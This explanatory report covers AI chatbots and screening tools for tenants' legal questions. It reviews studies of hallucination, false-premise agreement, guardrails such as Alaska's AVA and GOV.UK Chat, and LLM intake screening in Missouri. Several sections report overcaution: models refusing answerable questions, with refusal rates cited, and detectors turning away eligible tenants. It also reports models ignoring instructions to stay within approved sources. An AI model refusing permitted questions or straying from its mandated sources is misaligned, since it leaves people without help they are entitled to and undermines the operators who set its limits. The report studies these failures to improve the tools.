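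Follow-up questions help only if they bring out the relevant facts and evidence. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring responses in simulated consultations with the public and found that models often failed to connect what had happened to its legal consequences, or to ask about the evidence needed to prove it. Such a model might ask a tenant several questions about a broken boiler but not whether they told the landlord in writing.

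### False premises, changing answers and needless refusals

Tenants' questions often contain a mistaken assumption. A tenant in England might write, "My notice runs out on Friday, so I have to be gone by then. Can I leave my furniture?" Most tenants in England don't have to leave when a notice expires, because the landlord still needs a court order. An accurate answer about the furniture could still help the tenant give up their home. Models are trained to be helpful, so they tend to accept the assumption. The search can make this worse, since it will probably return pages about belongings instead of possession orders. A checker should read the question before the answer, note what the tenant assumes, and see whether the answer addresses it.

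The evidence on how well models resist false premises is mixed. The commercial tools in the Stanford study did well, and the tendency to agree with the user contributed to no more than 6% of any tool's hallucinations. But some of the premises were absurd, such as a pedestrian committing theft by blocking sunlight from a solar panel. Tenants' mistakes are usually more plausible. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested plausible premises, such as a filing duty that EU data protection law does not contain. Two systems built on GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 23% to 39% of their answers to the study's false-premise questions, which a legal expert wrote.

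A tool may also give different answers to the same question. One tenant might read that the landlord has 21 days to return the deposit, while a flatmate who words the question differently is told 30. This can happen because a model chooses among several likely continuations, and because a small change in wording can change which passages the search finds. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times with the model's randomness set to its minimum, and the answers still varied. The more often the most common answer recurred, the less likely it was to be wrong (a rank correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Repeating a question is therefore an easy way to spot answers that may be wrong. It can't prove an answer right, because a model that has learned a repealed rule may repeat it every time.

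Finally, the tool may refuse a question it could safely answer. If a tenant with broken heating asks how to request a repair inspection and gets only "I cannot give legal advice", they have lost a chance to get it fixed. The search may have missed the relevant page, or the operator may have written the system prompt too broadly. Strict automatic checks can also cause wrongful refusals. Barua and colleagues' system wrongly refused 1.8% of answerable housing questions, but 18.7% of those on privacy policies and 56% of those on commercial contracts. Refusals are easy to overlook in an audit because they contain no false statements, but a checker can recognise a wrongful one by finding the answer in the knowledge base.

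### Error rates for newer models

There seems to be no published figure for how often a tool built on a current model gives tenants wrong answers. The closest figure comes from Curran and colleagues, who tested four areas of law and found the highest error rate in housing. Lawyers found errors in 65% of the housing answers and major errors in 44%. Counting all errors, the housing rate was 55% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 79% for Sydney.

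Those numbers are alarming, but a legal aid organisation shouldn't apply them to its own tool. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old, and they were given no documents to work from. The lawyers graded each model's summary of the law it cited, not its answer to the tenant's question, which might have been right even if the summary was wrong. The researchers had also rewritten the Reddit posts as a sentence or two of neutral prose, so the models weren't tested on tenants' own wording.

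Das and colleagues give more recent figures for RAG systems answering questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. Their best system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, those rates rose to 34% and 23%. Replacing the keyword search with an embedding-based search raised GPT-5's rates on the original questions to 22% and 36%, so errors depend heavily on parts of the system other than the model.

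These rates also need some caution. The researchers report a stricter count that includes only claims the evidence contradicts. For several systems, this count is higher than the broader one, which should be impossible if both used the same reference text. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. But the pattern of errors is still useful to anyone who checks answers. On the civil code, 14 of the best system's 168 answers contained at least one unsupported claim, and 11 of those 14 contained only one.

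A single bad claim is hard to find in a long answer, and long answers are more likely to contain one. If each claim has the same independent chance p of being wrong, then for an answer with n claims:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The best system's answers on data protection averaged about 18 claims, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If unsupported claims occurred independently, about 24% of answers this long would contain at least one, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues measured. For an answer with five claims, the chance would be only 7%. Shorter answers are therefore safer in this respect, but they are more likely to leave something out.

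Barua and colleagues tested 150 housing-law questions drawn from documents covering several US states and cities, and they report a hallucination rate of zero. That number depends heavily on how their software checks an answer. A sentence passes if it cites a retrieved passage and either shares at least 10% of its words with that passage or is rated similar enough in meaning by an automatic score. If the passage reads "The landlord must return the deposit within 21 days", an answer that cites it but changes 21 to 30 would still pass, because seven of the answer's eight distinct words match. The researchers acknowledge that a rate of zero doesn't rule out legal errors. Their check may still be useful because it can block unsourced sentences, but it can't replace a person who checks details such as the deadline.

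Stricter grading produces much lower scores. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long research tasks and passed an answer only if it met every criterion on its grading list. Averaged across models, the pass rate ranged from 14.9% in family law to 44.2% in health law, with most other areas in the low to mid 20s. It was 20.4% for questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities and 29.9% for the rest. An answer that fails one criterion may still be useful to a lawyer, but its usefulness to a tenant depends on whether the missing point was the deadline.

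People would not necessarily do better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) cites a blinded study in which sixteen US law professors rated short answers to legal questions and preferred the models' answers to those of their peers. No one appears to have run an equivalent study with housing advisers and tenants' questions, and it would be one of the more useful ones to do.

In most of these tests, an expert has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order, a weakness that matters for tenants. Lou and Shin (2026) point this out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. They added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions. Accuracy generally fell for the three small OpenAI models they tried, and the models' ranking changed. The experiment was too small to show how much a tenant's own wording would reduce accuracy, and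 Lou and Shin found no study that measures this across several areas of law. But their results suggest that the model with the best score on a legal benchmark may not be the best one for tenants.

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes a set of US housing-law questions that an organisation could use to test a tool. One example is whether a landlord may serve eviction papers by certified mail if the first method fails. The published scores are for small models that are now outdated, and the questions are worded as a lawyer might ask them, so staff could put them to a current tool and then ask them again in the words their own callers use.

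### Judging whether an answer is warranted

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a single hallucination rate hides too much. They propose asking whether the law gives the tool sufficient grounds, or "warrant", for each important claim it makes to this person. A claim is warranted only if its source:

- exists
- supports the claim
- applies to the person's place and circumstances
- is current on the date of the answer
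- has the legal force the answer gives it, so that a government leaflet, for example, doesn't pass for a statute

In a public tool, a statement needs this check only if it might lead a reasonable person without legal training to act differently. For example, "you have 30 days" needs the check, but "deadlines vary" usually doesn't.

The proposal also evaluates how the tool responds when it can't support a full answer. In one example from the paper, a tenant writes that the landlord won't repair the heat and asks, "How many days do I have to file a claim?" without saying where they live. Taranukhin and Shwartz compare three replies. One gives a general deadline of 30 days, which no source can support because the place, the type of claim and the court are unknown. Another says, accurately, that the tool can't give legal advice, but withholds help that the tool could safely give. The reply they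 recommend explains that the deadline depends on the location, the lease, the date of notice and the court. It offers to describe the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks where the tenant lives and when they told the landlord.

An ordinary accuracy test might give the refusal full marks for containing no errors, or even accept the 30-day answer if it happened to match the rule in the grader's own state. The warrant approach fails both. It also gives more weight to serious mistakes:

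weighted error = weight of the unwarranted claims ÷ weight of all important claims

Suppose, for illustration, that an answer contains three sound claims weighted 1 each and an invented deadline weighted 5. The unweighted error rate is 25%, while the weighted rate is 63%. An answer also gets no credit for how it responded if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled in a high-risk case, such as one where the tenant could lose their home. To catch omissions, graders list the important claims in advance and measure how many the answer includes.

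This work takes lawyers' time, and lawyers won't always agree. Taranukhin and Shwartz say graders should record disagreement where the law is unsettled, and they recommend starting with a narrow subject, such as repairs in one state. They estimate that 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work. At that rate, a legal aid organisation could build a set of 30 questions about its most common housing problems in 15 to 30 hours.

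The approach is still untested on real tools. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 answers in their pilot themselves, to show that graders could tell a source that justifies the claim from one that is only real and relevant. They accept that the case for their method would be weaker if it rarely changed the verdict on real tools. Still, an adviser can already use the five conditions to check a single answer, and the repair question shows why the tenant's location should come first.

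## Limiting what the tool can say

A guardrail is a technical or procedural limit on what a tool may answer, use or pass on. Operators of public chatbots usually mention a closed knowledge base, which is meant to limit the tool to approved documents, and a disclaimer that tells people to double-check the answer. Neither is enough, because a model can still answer from what it learned in training, and most tenants can't check a legal answer even when a warning asks them to. Several other guardrails help, but nearly all also make the tool refuse some questions it could have answered well.

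### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System wanted a chatbot to guide people through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. It hoped the chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), would work like a low-cost version of its family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a US non-profit that supports courts, gave the first grant, and the company LawDroid built the tool. The team expected the project to take three months, but according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), it took well over a year and three months.

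Cyberjustice's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how court staff turned their legal information into question-and-answer pairs for AVA to draw on. AVA was not supposed to use anything else, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, even though the state has no law school. An NCSC consultant told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations "regardless of the model".

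A tool with a closed knowledge base can still give answers from outside it, because the knowledge base controls only which documents the software gives the model. The model also has what it learned in training, and it follows a prompt instruction to ignore that material most of the time, but not always. The risk is greatest when the approved documents have no good answer to the question.

The team tested AVA with 91 questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Staff recorded each answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then made changes, and the team repeated the process. This took so long that the court cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The shorter list included common questions, complicated ones and some that AVA had previously got wrong.

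Staff time was the main expense. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that a project like Alaska's can easily take about 30% of each team member's time, and Alaska's team included the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three attorneys. Model fees were small. LawDroid's founder said that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one setup, so a full run of 91 would have cost about 50 cents.

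Stacey Marz, the Alaska Court System's administrative director, had said AVA needed to be 100% accurate. She later lost confidence that a chatbot could do what the court's human facilitators do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete, and the court lowered its aims. The court released AVA in January 2026 and offers it to the public on its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page. No usage or accuracy figures since the launch seem to be public.

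The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page states that AVA gives information only from the court's own web pages, and warns that it may make mistakes. In testing, AVA gave information from other sources, and the court hasn't published evidence that this no longer happens. The court keeps transcripts and may let an outside organisation audit the answers and publish a report, which would help show whether it still does.

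### Setting the subject, the sources and the facts

**Narrowing the subject** stops the tool from answering questions about law that nobody has prepared it for, and makes the remaining answers easier to check. AVA covers only probate in Alaska and refers people with other problems to the court's self-help pages. But a narrow scope means the tool has to turn away everyone else, and it doesn't prevent errors within the subject. Real questions also often fall partly outside the subject. A tenant might tell a repairs chatbot that the boiler broke in March, that they stopped paying rent and that they now have a notice. If the tool answers only the part about the boiler, the tenant may not realise that the notice is more urgent.

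**Writing and dating the sources** prevents errors from outdated or contradictory pages. Runyon warns that conflicting sources often confuse models. This could happen if an organisation publishes a new notice period but leaves an old leaflet online. Each page should therefore state which place it covers and when someone last checked it. The tool can then stop using a page after its review date, but it will have to decline questions on that topic until a person approves a new version.

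Beagle+, a chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, Canada, refreshes its legal content every day instead of using hand-made pairs like AVA's. This takes less work, but a mistake on the website can reach users within a day. Beagle+ also repeated a common local belief that private car sales are always final, even though its content was approved. A tenancy tool could just as easily repeat the belief that a notice alone ends a tenancy.

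Cyberjustice reports that Beagle+ was 70% accurate with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4, and reached 99% after its developers improved the search, filtered responses and added legal oversight. The account doesn't give the number of questions used or identify who graded the answers, so the 99% figure warrants caution.

**Asking for the jurisdiction and the notice date** prevents the tool from guessing them. Form fields are more reliable than an instruction to the model because the software can require the tenant to choose a state before continuing. It can then search only that state's pages, which makes it much less likely to use another state's law. The form should also ask when and how the tenant received the notice, since the date printed on it may not be the one that counts legally.

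Asking users for missing facts before answering can reduce refusals. AVA responds to "Do I need to go to court?" by asking about the type of probate and the value of the estate, when it might otherwise have to decline or guess. But some tenants will give up at a form or enter the wrong date, and a tenant tool can't detect a wrong date that is plausible. An "I don't know" option would let tenants continue and get an answer that explains how to find the deadline without stating one.

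### Searching the approved sources

Searching the knowledge base gives the model current, local text to work from, but most search tools return their best matches even if none answers the question. If a tenant asks about eviction from a mobile home park and the knowledge base covers only apartments, the search will return pages about apartments, and the model may answer from those.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 557 factual questions, removed every Wikipedia passage that could answer them and let seven models search what was left. All seven gave wrong answers to a large share of the questions, and 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage the search returned.

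Changing how a tool searches can help it decline questions that its documents don't answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a method in which the model searches for explicit combinations of words instead of similar meanings. If several such searches find nothing, that is a clearer sign that the documents lack the answer. The researchers tested the method on three sets of 400 questions after removing the supporting passages. On average, correct refusals rose from 76.7% to 82.8%, and unsupported wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 8.3%, or about one question in twelve.

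### Requiring citations and checking the draft

The next guardrail requires a citation for every claim, which blocks legal statements that have no source. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, splits a draft into separate factual claims and compares each one only with the source it cites. It labels a claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and has further labels for missing citations and broken links. If a draft says that the landlord must return a deposit within 21 days and pay double if late, but the cited page mentions only the 21 days, the claim is partly supported. A claim with an invented citation fails even if another page would have supported it.

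Requiring citations doesn't prevent the tool from leaving things out or repeating rules from an outdated page. It can also stop the tool from giving tenants correct, useful information that no approved page contains.

Software is good at confirming that a citation exists but much less reliable at deciding whether the source supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, some of which Verma had altered. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when an unrelated case replaced the cited one. When the case was right but the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it didn't support the point.

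A checker's false alarms matter as much as its misses. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong page numbers but also flagged 13% of valid citations. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, a tool that withheld any answer with a flagged claim would withhold about half of all fully correct answers containing five claims. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of valid citations, which would reduce the share of correct answers withheld to about 19%, but it caught only 37% of the wrong page numbers. When Verma explicitly told the models to verify the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

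These models are no longer the newest, and Verma tested only citations to cases, while most answers to tenants cite statutes or guides. A short guide in plain language should be easier to check than a page from a court opinion. But *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) found a similar weakness with 838 claims about data protection and civil law. An automatic checker called RefChecker was very good at splitting answers into claims but less reliable at verifying them. It was especially weak at recognising contradictions, such as an answer that gives a different number of days from its source, which is the error tenants most need it to catch. Ordinary code could help check deadlines by comparing the numbers in the answer with those in the cited passage.

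Building these checks into the drafting process seems to help. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that audits each claim as it writes a legal answer and refuses when it can't support one. The system beat the strongest alternative by 11.3 points on a strict score. But each test question came with the relevant legal text, so the result shows little about tools that have to find the right text first.

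An operator must also decide what to do with a flagged claim. Deleting the sentence keeps the rest of the answer, but may remove an exception that the rest needs to be correct. Asking the model for a rewrite takes longer. If the claim is about a deadline, blocking the whole answer is safest, provided the tenant gets a phone number instead.

### Declining when no source supports an answer

If no source supports an answer, the tool should say so. Most operators try to ensure this with an instruction in the system prompt, but the newest models don't reliably follow it. Chandradevan and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" unless they had supporting evidence. On questions whose answers the researchers had removed, this raised the rate of "unknown" or similar replies from 1.4% to only 17.3%. In a separate test, the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable,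 and the two models declined to answer 3.2% of the time. Otherwise they answered from memory, and they were right on 39% of the questions.

The same report worked well on three smaller models, raising their average from 24% to 84%. A stronger model can therefore be worse at staying within its sources, perhaps because it has learned more. The exact rates won't carry over to tenants' questions, because the test used general knowledge, which models learn far better than local housing law, and a legal tool would normally have longer instructions. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that a better model will stay within a closed knowledge base.

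Letting ordinary code decide whether to answer is safer than leaving it to the model. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system for checking spoken legal and medical claims, returns "not covered" if the search finds no rule, if the model cites none, or if the software can't read the model's output. In these cases, a tenancy tool could send a fixed message with the helpline's number instead of text written by the model.

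Detecting that the search has failed is the hard part. Chandradevan and colleagues tested four automatic detectors with one of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of questions. The first three could refuse only a limited number of answerable questions, while the fourth had no such limit.

| Detector | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the search scores | 16% and 37% | Limit of 5% |
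| A model that rates how well passages match | 26% and 39% | Limit of 5% |
| The same model, set more strictly | 46% and 61% | Limit of 10% |
| A language model that judges each passage | 61% and 71% | 28% and 36% |

The researchers set the limits using separate practice questions, and with some models the actual rate of wrongful refusals reached 23%. Suppose 1,000 tenants each ask a question and the knowledge base can't answer 100 of them. At the lower of its two results, the strictest detector would stop 61 of those 100 but also turn away 252 of the 900 tenants the service could have helped. The simplest detector would turn away only about 45 of the 900, but it would stop just 16 of the 100. The strictest detector makes sense for questions about court deadlines if tenants who are turned away can reach someone by phone, but for repair requests it would mostly frustrate people.

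Models also refuse too much even without a detector. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions even though it had enough information. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on questions made unanswerable by, for example, removing a fact or inserting a contradiction. GPT-4o, the model HANA uses, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it could have answered.

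Muhamed and colleagues also scored whether a model gave the right reason for refusing. When questions involved several documents, the best model gave the right reason only 47.4% of the time. The reason matters because a tenant can supply a missing date, but only staff can fix two guides that contradict each other. The models they tested are now old, but the study shows how much refusal varies between models. An operator that switches models, as North Carolina's LIA has done, can change how often its tool refuses even if its documents stay the same.

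### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, is a much larger test of a closed knowledge base. It answers questions about government services from about 80,000 pages of official guidance, using Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools.

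The test for accuracy was fairly strict, since an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The published figures don't show how many of these left out something as important as a deadline, and they include no result for housing.

GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer when people phrased a question ambiguously, so the developers had it ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer, 9% get a flawed one and 12% get none. Users can't yet transfer from the chat to an adviser.

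The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick the tool into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, about 2% of all questions. Government Digital Service says its guardrails stopped every one. That is a good result, but the count would not include attempts that nobody noticed. The result also has little bearing on the main risk for tenants, which is getting a wrong answer to an honest question.

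Some guardrails had other drawbacks. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. The developers could show the first part of an answer before the model finished the rest, but they would have to redesign some of the safety checks. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* adds that the tool offers no translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers will be accurate. This prevents translation errors, but people who don't read English well get no help from the tool. A housing chatbot with the same rule would exclude many of the tenants who have the most trouble getting advice elsewhere.

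The government officially launched the tool in its app in May 2026, after a quiet release in March. By then more than 7,800 people had used it, and Hargrove (2026) says in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that it performed as well as in the recent pilot. Within days, the tax expert Dan Neidle had found misleading answers. He asked whether a £1,000 pay rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the tool replied that the scheme "does not have an upper income limit", but the limit is £100,000.

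The answers to the critic's questions show that a tool can contradict official rules even when it draws only on official guidance. LBC doesn't explain whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it. The critic asked only a few questions and was looking for mistakes, so the results don't measure an error rate or contradict the 90% figure.

### Warnings and links

Operators like disclaimers because they are easy to add and don't require the tool to refuse anything. AVA's users must read and agree to important information before they start, and each answer links to the court pages it is based on. GOV.UK Chat also links each point to its source and encourages people to check the answers. The Government Digital Service found that users expected accuracy warnings and appreciated the features that made checking easy. It doesn't report how often they opened the links, or whether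 those who did noticed any errors.

There is little good evidence on whether disclaimers make people more careful. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some saw the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

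This evidence is weak because the sample was small and highly educated, and nobody had to act on what they read. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.26 when it was at the top. The study can't show that disclaimers never work, but it fits the behaviour of the people in Stanford's 2023 interviews who said they distrusted a chatbot yet still believed the number of days it gave them.

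A link is more useful than a general warning because it gives the tenant something to check. It works best for catching a wrong number, if it opens at the sentence that contains the right one. Omissions are hard to catch this way, because the tenant would have to read the whole page and recognise what the answer left out.

A more specific warning might work better than "AI can make mistakes". If a tenant asks about court papers, the tool could display, "Your deadline depends on when and how you received these papers. Call the court clerk today to confirm it," and give the clerk's number. Operators could write these messages in advance for the few topics where a mistake could make someone lose their home, and have the software add them whenever a user mentions a notice, a summons or a court date.

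## Using AI to screen applicants for help

Screening is the part of intake that determines whether a legal aid organisation can help someone. An applicant wrongly refused by a screening tool may lose their only chance of a free lawyer, whereas a tenant can try another website if a chatbot wrongly refuses to answer a question. Screening and intake were among the most discussed uses of AI at the Legal Services Corporation's technology conference in January 2026, according to LawNext's *At the Legal Services Corporation's Innovation Conference, Talk of Radical Collaboration* (2026). Some US organisations already let software do much of this work. Legal Services Corporation's *ITC26 Livestream Schedule* (2026) lists a session on voice agents in Tennessee, Chicago and North Carolina that began conducting intake and triage independently in 2025.

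### Fixed rules and changing priorities

Ordinary code suits screening rules that have a definite answer, such as an income limit. US organisations that receive LSC money must set their income ceiling no higher than 125% of the federal poverty guidelines, under a rule that the Federal Register (2026) restates each year with new figures. For 2026, that means $19,950 for a person living alone in most states, according to PolicyRisk's *Legal Aid Income Limits Updated*. Code that compares an applicant's income with the ceiling gives the same result every time, and staff can test it with an income one dollar above the limit. However, an applicant above the ceiling may qualify under an exception if their income is below 200% of the guidelines, or $31,920, so code that checks only the ceiling would wrongly refuse some of these people.

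Other rules describe which cases the organisation wants to take. They may give priority to "severe" repair problems or to tenants "facing eviction", and staff must judge whether an applicant's situation fits. These priorities can change from week to week as grants end or lawyers leave. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* (2025) describes internal guides of up to seven pages, with sub-rules that differ by zip code and type of problem. Organisations rarely publish these guides, partly because they worry that applicants would misread them and decide not to apply.

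To put such a guide into code, a programmer would have to turn every phrase into questions with fixed answers, and do it again whenever the guide changed. With a language model, staff can paste in the guide as it stands, and applicants can describe the problem in their own words. That saves a lot of work, but nobody can read the program to see whom it will refuse, so the organisation has to find out by testing.

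### The Missouri test

Steenhuis and Westermann ran the most detailed of these tests, using the housing rules of three legal aid programmes in Missouri. The rules differed a great deal. Those for eastern Missouri, which includes St. Louis, were 3,792 characters long, compared with 1,437 for mid-Missouri and 1,030 for the Kansas City area. Mid-Missouri's rules listed 12 grounds for taking a case. Only one of the three programmes accepted disputes over security deposits.

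The researchers had ChatGPT generate stories of tenants with landlord problems, then reworded them to include common and borderline cases. They paired each of the 16 stories with each programme's rules, making 48 pairs, and decided whether the model should accept the applicant, deny them or ask a follow-up question in each case. In one story, a tenant has a leaking roof and broken heating that the landlord hasn't fixed despite being asked. The model should accept this tenant under the eastern Missouri rules, which cover tenants whose landlords have been told about bad conditions and haven't fixed them.

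Eight models answered all 48 pairs, and GPT-4-turbo did best. It denied 20 applicants, 19 of them correctly, out of 25 who should have been denied. Three standard measures summarise this:

precision = correct denials ÷ all denials the model made = 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95

recall = correct denials ÷ all cases it should have denied = 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84

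For denials, precision falls when the model denies people it shouldn't, and recall falls when it fails to deny people it should. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. Steenhuis and Westermann also calculated F1 for acceptances and questions, then averaged the three scores, giving more weight to the more common responses. GPT-4-turbo had a weighted F1 of 0.82 and gave the right response to 39 of the 48 pairs (81%).

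A weighted F1 is a poor guide to whether a screening tool is safe, because it gives no extra weight to wrong denials. The number of denials each model made can be worked out from its precision and recall:

| Model | Correct denials (out of 25) | Wrong denials | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19 | 1 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 2 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 0 | 0.65 |
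| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 0 | 0.56 |

The F1 ranking mostly reflects how often each model denied applicants. GPT-4o-mini came second although it made the most wrong denials, and the six models that never wrongly denied anyone scored lowest. A legal aid organisation that chose its model by F1 would have passed over all six. But those six would have saved staff less time, since they let through more than half of the people the programme couldn't help.

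All eight models tended to avoid denying applicants. Together they wrongly denied three applicants, wrongly accepted 49 and asked 83 unnecessary questions, 76 of them when they should have denied the applicant. Steenhuis and Westermann conclude that even the weakest models could be seen as safe for screening. That conclusion is reasonable if a person reviews every applicant the tool doesn't accept, but otherwise the test was far too small to support it.

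One of GPT-4-turbo's 20 denials was wrong, an error rate of 5%. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates consistent with that result, runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The uncertainty is larger still because the 20 denials came from only 16 stories. None of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's denials was wrong, but it made only seven, and that result is consistent with an error rate as high as 41%.

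The share of denials that are wrong also depends on how many applicants qualify. GPT-4-turbo denied one of the 18 applicants it should have accepted and 19 of the 25 it should have denied. Suppose those rates held for 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 qualified. The tool would deny about 44 people wrongly and 152 correctly, so more than a fifth of its denials would be mistakes. If only 250 qualified, about 2% of its denials would be mistakes. An organisation therefore can't assume that its share of wrong denials will match the share in another programme's test.

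The scores are outdated because all eight models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should apply a written rule much more reliably. GPT-4-turbo also had an advantage because the researchers had refined their instructions on it. The kinds of mistake are more useful than the scores. The model missed that mid-Missouri took deposit disputes only if they involved more than $300, failed to connect a support animal with disability discrimination, and overlooked a hint that a tenant might already have a trial date. Gemini's content filter blocked a story from a domestic violence survivor whose landlord wouldn't renew her lease, so an applicant in serious need could have got no response.

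Some of the model's apparent errors were mistakes by the researchers. In one case, a landlord was threatening to throw out a tenant who had a support animal. The researchers had marked the case as a denial, but the model responded with questions about whether the tenant lived in Kansas City and whether the landlord had filed for eviction. Those questions were appropriate because tenants in Kansas City qualify if they are merely at risk of eviction. This suggests that an organisation could use AI with less risk by running the tool on cases its staff plan to refuse and rechecking those where the tool's result differs.

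### What the model failed to ask

The 48 pairs tested only the model's first response. To test whole conversations, Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 11 in which a simulated tenant gave out facts a little at a time. A managing attorney at the eastern Missouri programme rated them and judged the overall result correct in eight (73%). In seven (63%), the model missed follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. It also didn't recognise how serious some conditions were, such as flimsy doors or locks.

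The attorney nevertheless gave the tool five out of five for overall satisfaction. The researchers suspect that a supervising attorney wants enough detail to decide whether to represent an applicant, while the tool was meant only to establish whether the applicant met the minimum requirements for a full interview. That difference probably explains some of the missed questions. But a missing fact can also turn an acceptance into a denial, and the denial will look reasonable to anyone who later reads the conversation. With one rater and 11 invented conversations, the study can't show how often this happens.

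The Missouri programmes put the tool online as an optional self-check. It takes about five minutes on a phone and costs about five cents per use, and callers on hold hear about it in a recorded message. Staff hoped that people with no chance of help would find out before waiting for hours. Stanford Legal Design Lab stresses that applicants can still call regardless of the tool's prediction. But nobody appears to have published how many did so after being assessed as probably ineligible, so it is hard to tell how many people the tool puts off.

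The eastern Missouri programme has since won $78,200 from LSC to plan an AI-driven intake system for phone and web, according to *LSC Awards Grants to Two Missouri Legal Aid Programs*.

### Sorting problems by type

Identifying someone's legal problem is easier than deciding whether they qualify for help, and the evidence for it is better. In *That's So FETCH*, Steenhuis (2025) tested the FETCH classifier on 419 real requests to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service, including their spelling mistakes. FETCH sends each request to three inexpensive language models and two older text-matching programs, which vote on a label from a list of 244. It then shows the applicant the two labels with the most support. If the votes are inconclusive, the applicant answers up to three questions. If someone writes "I am getting kicked out", for example, the questions establish whether they are facing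 an eviction or some other civil problem.

FETCH scored 97.4%, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5 alone and about 87% for each of the three small models. FETCH's lead over GPT-5 is about three requests, and Steenhuis accepts that it is probably due to chance. He also emphasises that FETCH costs a third as much, but at his prices GPT-5 would cost only about $330 a year for 100,000 requests, so the saving should not decide which one a referral service uses.

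The scoring was generous, giving an answer full marks if either of its two labels matched the one staff had chosen and half marks if only the broad category was right. For about 300 of the requests, staff had recorded only one of 15 broad categories, so the result is better evidence of how well FETCH tells housing from family law than of how well it tells a lockout from a deposit dispute. Steenhuis attributes four of the 11 errors to the staff who labelled the requests. None of the errors he lists involved a dispute between landlord and tenant, but one involved a person whose neighbour had harassed and stalked them. Staff had filed that request under property disputes between neighbours, and FETCH suggested neighbour disputes and personal injury.

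The test covered only one kind of denial. FETCH can conclude that an applicant has no legal problem, but the dataset contained just 19 such cases, which Steenhuis considers too few for a proper analysis. In one, a person wrote that arthritis in their ankle made it hard to walk, and staff had assigned no attorney. FETCH asked whether the person needed benefits or had trouble getting around their home. For a tenant, the second question could reveal that the landlord must allow changes to the flat. In Oregon, anyone the software screens out can call a member of staff.

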